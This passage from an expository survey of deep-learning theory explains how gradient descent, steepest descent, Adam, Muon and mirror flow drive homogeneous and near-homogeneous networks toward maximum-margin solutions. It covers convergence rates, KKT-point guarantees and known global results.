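In all three cases, the measured margin rose towards the predicted maximum during training. For addition, each neuron's input weights ended up with almost all their power in one frequency. In a ReLU network trained with ordinary weight decay, which the theorem doesn't cover, a typical neuron had about 90% of this power in one frequency.

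These runs used a small explicit penalty on the $L_{2,3}$ or $L_{2,5}$ norm. Wei and colleagues proved that the normalised margin of the penalised loss's global minimiser approaches the largest possible value as the penalty goes to zero, but Morwani and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent finds this minimiser. Their results also do not show what gradient flow would do without a penalty, because the limit theorems for gradient flow concern the Euclidean norm.

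*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the formula to sums of $k$ numbers, with a sufficient width of $2^{2k-1}(p-1)/2$, which quadruples with each additional number. For four numbers modulo 47, this is 2,944 neurons, and a trained network of that width used every frequency.

The activation also affects the margin. In *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, Huang and Li (2025) construct sine networks with large normalised margins for sums of many numbers, whereas the margins of the best known ReLU solutions shrink exponentially with the number of terms. In their experiments, wide networks with larger normalised margins had higher test accuracy. These networks were trained with AdamW and Muon, so the experiments do not test gradient flow.

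*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) follows two-layer networks from the start of training to the final solution. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) derives formulas for the expected loss over time in a simplified problem that resembles the quadratic network. A proof that unpenalised gradient flow reaches the largest margin on modular addition would have to connect an account of training like these with the formula for $\gamma^*$, or with its counterpart for the Euclidean norm.

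## Convergence speed, other optimisers and other networks

In practice, training stops after finitely many steps, uses random batches, often relies on an optimiser such as Adam, and is applied to networks that are not exactly homogeneous. Much of Lyu and Li's theorem still holds under each of these changes, and late in training the weights still approach the direction of a KKT point of some margin problem. Guarantees that this point is globally optimal hold in far fewer cases.

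### How fast a network approaches the largest margin

Under gradient flow with the exponential loss, $\|\theta\|^L$ grows like $\log t$ for a homogeneous network of any degree $L$. This alone doesn't show that the decision boundary converges slowly, because the thresholds of a ReLU network might move the boundary to the right place long before the weights are large. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, proved that they do not in a network with just two neurons,

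$$f(x) = \max(0,\, w_1x + b_1) - \max(0,\, w_2x + b_2).$$

The training set has two examples, $x = 1$ with label $+1$ and $x = -1$ with label $-1$. The output weights are fixed, so the network has degree 1. Once the average exponential loss is below 0.5, the direction of $(w_1, b_1, w_2, b_2)$ converges under gradient flow to that of $(1, 1, -1, 1)$. The proof rules out any other KKT point by checking every activation pattern, so this limit has the largest margin for the architecture. Its decision boundary is at $x = 0$, as far as possible from both examples.

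Late in training, each neuron is active only on its own example. That example changes $w_1$ and $b_1$ by equal amounts, so $c_1 = w_1 - b_1$ stays constant, and so does $c_2 = w_2 + b_2$. Both margins grow like $\log t$, and the difference between them vanishes. The boundary is therefore at

$$x^* = \frac{b_2 - b_1}{w_1 - w_2} \;\approx\; \frac{c_1 + c_2}{2\log t}.$$

Training never removes the initial imbalance $c_1 + c_2$, but the imbalance matters less as the weights grow. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved that for gradient descent with steps of at most 0.5, the distance from the examples to the boundary is below its maximum by $\Theta(1/\log t)$ after $t$ steps, for almost every starting point with a loss below 0.5.

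Suppose the network starts with $w_1 = 2.8$, $w_2 = -0.3$ and zero thresholds, and the step size is 0.3. The boundary starts at zero, the best position, but moves to 0.20 in about a hundred steps. It then drifts back, reaching 0.088 after a million steps and 0.045 after a trillion.

The normalised margin converges faster than the boundary. In this network it falls short of its maximum by about $(c_1^2 + c_2^2)/(4\log^2 t)$, and after a million steps it has reached 98.8% of that maximum. So a network can be close to optimal in normalised margin, the measure the theorems use, while its boundary is still visibly off centre.

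Of 10,000 simulated runs from a standard random start with zero thresholds, 2,368 fitted both examples. In about 10% of these, the imbalance $(c_1 + c_2)/2$ has a size of at least 1. In those runs, bringing the boundary within 0.01 of the centre takes weights of about 100 in total, and so more than $10^{43}$ steps. Smorodinsky and colleagues think larger networks are unlikely to be faster, because they can contain such a pair of neurons, but they have only a plausibility argument for this.

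Increasing the step size as the loss falls avoids the logarithmic slowdown, as it does for networks with fixed neuron directions. In the two-neuron network, each margin would then grow by a roughly constant amount per step. Earlier in training, however, a step that is too large can permanently switch off a ReLU neuron.

### Finite steps and random batches

Lyu and Li's result for finite steps applies only to networks smoother than ReLU networks, trained on the whole training set at every step. Schechtman and Schreuder (2025), in *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks*, removed both restrictions. They analyse training with a constant step size $\gamma$ and random batches, and allow ReLU networks of any depth without thresholds. Their main assumption is that the normalised margin eventually stays above some positive number.

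Under this assumption, $\|\theta\|^L$ grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, and the normalised margin converges to a positive limit. The direction of the weights approaches the set of KKT points, though it may keep moving within that set. KKT points satisfy the first-order conditions for maximising the margin, so this result does not guarantee that the margin is the largest possible.

A constant step size works because the direction of the weights moves by smaller and smaller amounts. With the exponential loss, one step changes the direction by an amount of order

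$$\gamma\,\|\theta\|^{L-2}\sum_i e^{-m_i},$$

which goes to zero as the margins grow. The random error from sampling a batch averages to zero and shrinks by the same factor. Late training thus approximates gradient ascent on the normalised margin over the unit sphere, with steps that decay without any schedule. The step size can be arbitrarily large as long as the assumption about the margin holds.

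That assumption leaves a gap. Under gradient flow, the smoothed margin cannot fall once the loss is below 1, so reaching that loss once is enough. A finite step across a ReLU kink or an unlucky batch can lower the smoothed margin, and nobody has proved in general that training recovers.

Schechtman and Schreuder also treat the case in which the normalised margin may tend to zero. They assume instead that the weights grow to infinity and that the raw margins grow a little faster than a multiple of $\log\|\theta\|$. For a degree-2 network with a weight norm of 1,000, a raw margin of about 7 is enough, which corresponds to a normalised margin of 0.000007. In this case, training with random batches also requires step sizes that decrease to zero.

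The normalised margin still converges, but possibly to zero. If its limit is positive, the direction approaches KKT points as before. If its limit is zero, the direction approaches points where the margin on the sphere has zero slope, and these can be useless as classifiers. For example, if every neuron is inactive on one training example, that example's margin and its gradient are both zero, so no small change to the weights increases the margin to first order.

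### Steepest descent in other norms

Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given Euclidean length. *Steepest descent* does the same for any other norm $\|\cdot\|$. With $\|g\|_* = \max_{\|u\|=1} u\cdot g$ for the dual norm, its continuous version is

$$\dot\theta = \arg\min_{\|u\| \le \|\nabla R\|_*} u\cdot\nabla R(\theta).$$

Steepest descent under the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute weights, is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest absolute weight, it is sign descent, which changes all weights by the same amount.

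Different optimisers can maximise the margin relative to different norms. Consider a linear classifier with a single example $x = (2, 1)$ and label $+1$. Coordinate descent puts all new weight on the first input and approaches the direction $(1, 0)$, gradient descent approaches $(2, 1)$, and sign descent approaches $(1, 1)$. These directions have the largest margins relative to the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, respectively.

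Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, extended Lyu and Li's theorem to every norm. Their proof that the smoothed margin cannot fall is shorter than the original, which split the motion into radial and tangential parts and so worked only for the Euclidean norm. By the definition of steepest descent, $\|\dot\theta\| = \|\nabla R\|_*$ and the loss falls at the rate $\|\dot\theta\|^2$. Homogeneity and the definition of the dual norm give

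$$L\,R\log\frac1R \;\le\; -\theta\cdot\nabla R \;\le\; \|\theta\|\,\|\dot\theta\|.$$

Therefore

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\log\frac1R = \frac{\|\dot\theta\|^2}{R\log(1/R)} \;\ge\; \frac{L\,\|\dot\theta\|}{\|\theta\|} \;\ge\; L\,\frac{d}{dt}\log\|\theta\|,$$

which says that $\log(1/R)/\|\theta\|^L$ never decreases. The argument works only if the margin and the algorithm use the same norm. Every limit point of the direction is then a KKT point of the problem of minimising $\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$, in that norm, subject to all margins being at least 1. Tsilivis and colleagues name each margin after the dual norm, so what they call the $\ell_1$ margin is the $\ell_\infty$ margin of most other papers. We name margins after the norm of the weights.

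A larger margin did not explain test accuracy in their experiments. They trained networks on data labelled by a sparse network. Coordinate descent should have the right bias for such data, and it did generalise best. But when they trained with gradient descent until the network fitted the data and only then switched to coordinate descent, test accuracy barely improved. They conclude that the early phase of training, before the margin theorems apply, matters for generalisation.

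### Adam and Muon

Adam, a standard optimiser for large networks, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If gradients change slowly, this ratio is close to $+1$ or $-1$, so Adam behaves like sign descent. Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, keeps a running average of the gradient matrix and replaces all the singular values of that average with 1. This is steepest descent for the spectral norm, the largest singular value.

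Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that Adam's limiting direction is a KKT point of the margin-maximization problem for the $\ell_\infty$ norm. For Muon, the norm is the largest spectral norm of any layer. When Muon trains the matrices and Adam trains the remaining weights, as many practitioners do, the norm is the larger of the two, with Muon's part rescaled by the ratio of the two learning rates.

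These theorems are first-order, and they assume more than Lyu and Li did. They require continuous time, a network with continuous gradients, and weights whose direction converges to one with a positive margin. The learning rate $\eta(t)$ must shrink faster than $t^{1/L-1}$, but slowly enough that its integral is infinite. A rate of $1/t$ meets both conditions for every degree $L$.

Adam and Muon take steps of size about $\eta(t)$ however small the gradient is, so the weights grow at most like the integral of $\eta$. The logarithm of the gradient then changes at a rate of about $\|\theta\|^{L-1}\eta(t)$. This rate tends to zero under the condition on the learning rate, so the optimisers' running averages, taken over a fixed window of recent gradients, approach the current gradient. Because the steps do not shrink with the gradient, the weights can also grow faster than logarithmically. With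 $\eta(t) = t^{-0.8}$, as in the experiments, they can grow like $t^{0.2}$.

Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to tell even from odd handwritten digits until the loss reached $10^{-8}$. Muon reached the largest margin in its own norm, gradient descent in the Euclidean norm, and Adam and sign descent with momentum in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The direction of the weights barely changed in the second half of training. The results were similar for ReLU networks, but the proof for those networks also requires the gradients to converge in direction, which did not seem to happen in the runs.

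The theorem for Adam leaves out the small constant that practical versions add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Once gradients are much smaller than that constant, Adam behaves like gradient descent, and earlier analyses that kept the constant found a bias towards the Euclidean margin. In one run with the default constant of $10^{-8}$, Tsilivis and colleagues saw Adam first raise the $\ell_\infty$ margin, then lower it and slowly raise the Euclidean margin. The second phase appeared only at losses below $10^{-7}$, so most practical runs would end before reaching it.

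### Mirror flow

Mirror flow changes the geometry through a convex function $\psi$ of the weights, called the potential:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\nabla\psi(\theta) = -\nabla R(\theta).$$

Setting $\psi = \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$ gives ordinary gradient flow. Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) studied two other families of $\psi$ in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*.

The *hyperbolic entropy* multiplies the speed of each weight $\theta_i$ by $\sqrt{\theta_i^2 + \lambda}$, where $\lambda > 0$ is a constant, so large weights move faster and the solution tends to be sparse. The limit is a KKT point for the $\ell_1$ norm. The proof rewrites the flow as gradient flow on a different homogeneous network and applies Lyu and Li's theorem to that network.

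The other family has the potential $\tfrac1p\|\theta\|_p^p + \tfrac\lambda2\|\theta\|^2$ with $p \ge 2$. For $p > 2$, it makes large weights change more slowly and spreads the solution over many weights. Its limit is a KKT point for the $\ell_p$ norm, the $p$-th root of the sum of the $p$-th powers of the absolute weights.

The constant $\lambda$ doesn't affect the limit but can make it take too long to reach. For the hyperbolic entropy with $D$ weights, the quantity that controls growth is $\sum_i\sqrt{\theta_i^2 + \lambda}$, which resembles the $\ell_1$ norm only once it is well above $D\sqrt\lambda$. Since its $L$-th power grows like $\log t$, reaching that size takes time of about $e^{(D\sqrt\lambda)^L}$, which is $e^{100}$ for 100 weights, degree 2 and $\lambda = 0.01$. Jacobs and Montúfar recommend $\lambda = 1/D^2$, which removes the delay.

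| Method | Norm of the margin | Main extra conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | $\ell_1$ | none |
| Gradient descent | $\ell_2$ | none |
| Sign descent | $\ell_\infty$ | none |
| Adam without the constant | $\ell_\infty$ | smooth network, decaying learning rate, direction converges |
| Muon | largest spectral norm of any layer | as for Adam |
| Mirror flow, hyperbolic entropy | $\ell_1$ | small $\lambda$ to get there in reasonable time |
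| Mirror flow, smoothed $p$-th power | $\ell_p$, $p \ge 2$ | small $\lambda$ to get there in reasonable time |

For networks, all the guarantees in the table are first-order. All except those for Adam and Muon hold in continuous time and allow ReLU.

### A different global problem for each norm

Chizat and Bach's 2020 theorem is global because the margin problem for the Euclidean norm becomes convex when the network is described by its distribution of neurons. Other norms need other descriptions. In a two-layer ReLU network, let neuron $j$, with input weights $a_j$ and output weight $b_j$, have mass $\mu_j = |b_j|\,\|a_j\|_p$. Jacobs and Montúfar show for $p = 1$ and $p \ge 2$ that, once each neuron's input and output weights are optimally rescaled, minimising the $\ell_p$ norm of all weights is equivalent to minimising $\sum_j \mu_j^{p/2}$.

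This cost is proportional to the mass only at $p = 2$. Splitting one neuron into four equal copies that together compute the same function leaves the cost unchanged at $p = 2$, doubles it at $p = 1$ and halves it at $p = 3$.

For the $\ell_1$ norm, a half-and-half mixture of two single-neuron networks can therefore need a larger norm than either of them, and the problem over distributions is not convex. For $p > 2$, extra width always lowers the norm needed for a given output, so no largest margin over all widths exists. Dividing the output by the width and limiting the average of $\|w\|_p^p$ over neurons restores a largest margin. The resulting problem is convex but differs for each $p$. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the neurons would be distributed over a cube.

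Even with the right convex problem, the 2020 proof would not apply to sign descent, because it relies on neurons with high scores growing exponentially faster than the others. Sign descent changes every weight at the same speed, so high-scoring neurons have no such advantage.

### Networks that are only approximately homogeneous

Thresholds beyond the first layer, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and smooth activations such as GELU all break homogeneity. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to networks that are nearly homogeneous. A network is *near-homogeneous* of degree $L$ if the two sides of Euler's identity, $\theta\cdot\nabla f = Lf$, differ by at most a polynomial of degree $L - 1$ in $\|\theta\|$, and if the output and its gradient grow no faster than those of a homogeneous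 network of degree $L$. Residual networks without normalisation layers qualify. Softmax attention and normalisation layers do not, because their outputs stay bounded for inputs of any size.

The training loss $R$ must also become small enough to outweigh the error in homogeneity. For example, a single neuron with a residual term, $f(x) = b\max(0, a\cdot x) + a\cdot x$, is not homogeneous because the residual term has degree 1 in the weights instead of 2. If the inputs have length at most 1, the loss must satisfy $R < e^{-\|\theta\|}$ at some time. At a weight norm of 10 this requires a loss below about 0.00005, whereas any loss below 1 is enough for a homogeneous network.

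Under these two conditions, a corrected smoothed margin increases, the norm of the weights grows like $(\log t)^{1/L}$ and their direction converges. The limit concerns the *homogenised* network, which keeps only the terms of highest degree. In the example this is $b\max(0, a\cdot x)$, without the residual term.

The proof that the limit is a KKT point also requires the network's gradients to approach those of a homogeneous network, which must itself have continuous gradients. This rules out ReLU networks, and also ordinary GELU networks because they turn into ReLU networks at large weights. For these, Cai and colleagues prove that the direction converges, but not that its limit is a KKT point. Networks with squared GELU activations are smooth enough. For twice-differentiable networks, the results also hold for gradient descent with any constant step size, provided that the loss first falls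 below a threshold, which is lower for larger steps.

The bound on the relative gap between the corrected and the normalised margin shrinks like $(\log t)^{-1/L}$, which is slower for deeper networks. An 18-layer residual network without normalisation has degree 18, so halving the bound requires $\log t$ to grow by a factor of $2^{18}$, or about 260,000.

It is also mostly unknown whether training reaches the required loss. If the homogenised network can classify the data, some weights satisfy the condition, but gradient flow still has to reach them. Cai and colleagues prove that it does for a two-neuron leaky ReLU network with residual connections, trained from zero on linearly separable data where every example has a mirror image with the opposite label.

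### Where global guarantees exist

Training with finite steps is guaranteed to reach the globally largest margin for linear classifiers, networks with fixed neuron directions and the two-neuron network above. Combining two existing theorems adds another case. Frei and colleagues proved that the margin problem for a leaky ReLU network on nearly orthogonal data has exactly one KKT point when only the input weights are trained. Schechtman and Schreuder's theorem then implies that training with a constant step size and random batches approaches that point, and hence the largest margin, as long as the normalised margin stays bounded away from zero. The 2020 theorem for wide networks still requires gradient flow.

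Gradient flow is guaranteed to reach the largest margin in fully connected linear networks of any depth, but deep networks with nonlinear activations have no such global guarantee. Other optimisers have a global guarantee for linear classifiers, where the margin problem is convex in every norm. None of the theorems above gives them one for nonlinear networks.

Thresholds in the first layer do not weaken the results, because they preserve homogeneity. For networks with thresholds in later layers or residual connections, the results on the margin establish first-order optimality at best. The closest global result is the May 2026 theorem on wide shallow models with activations such as GELU, but it assumes convergence and concerns the training loss, not the margin.
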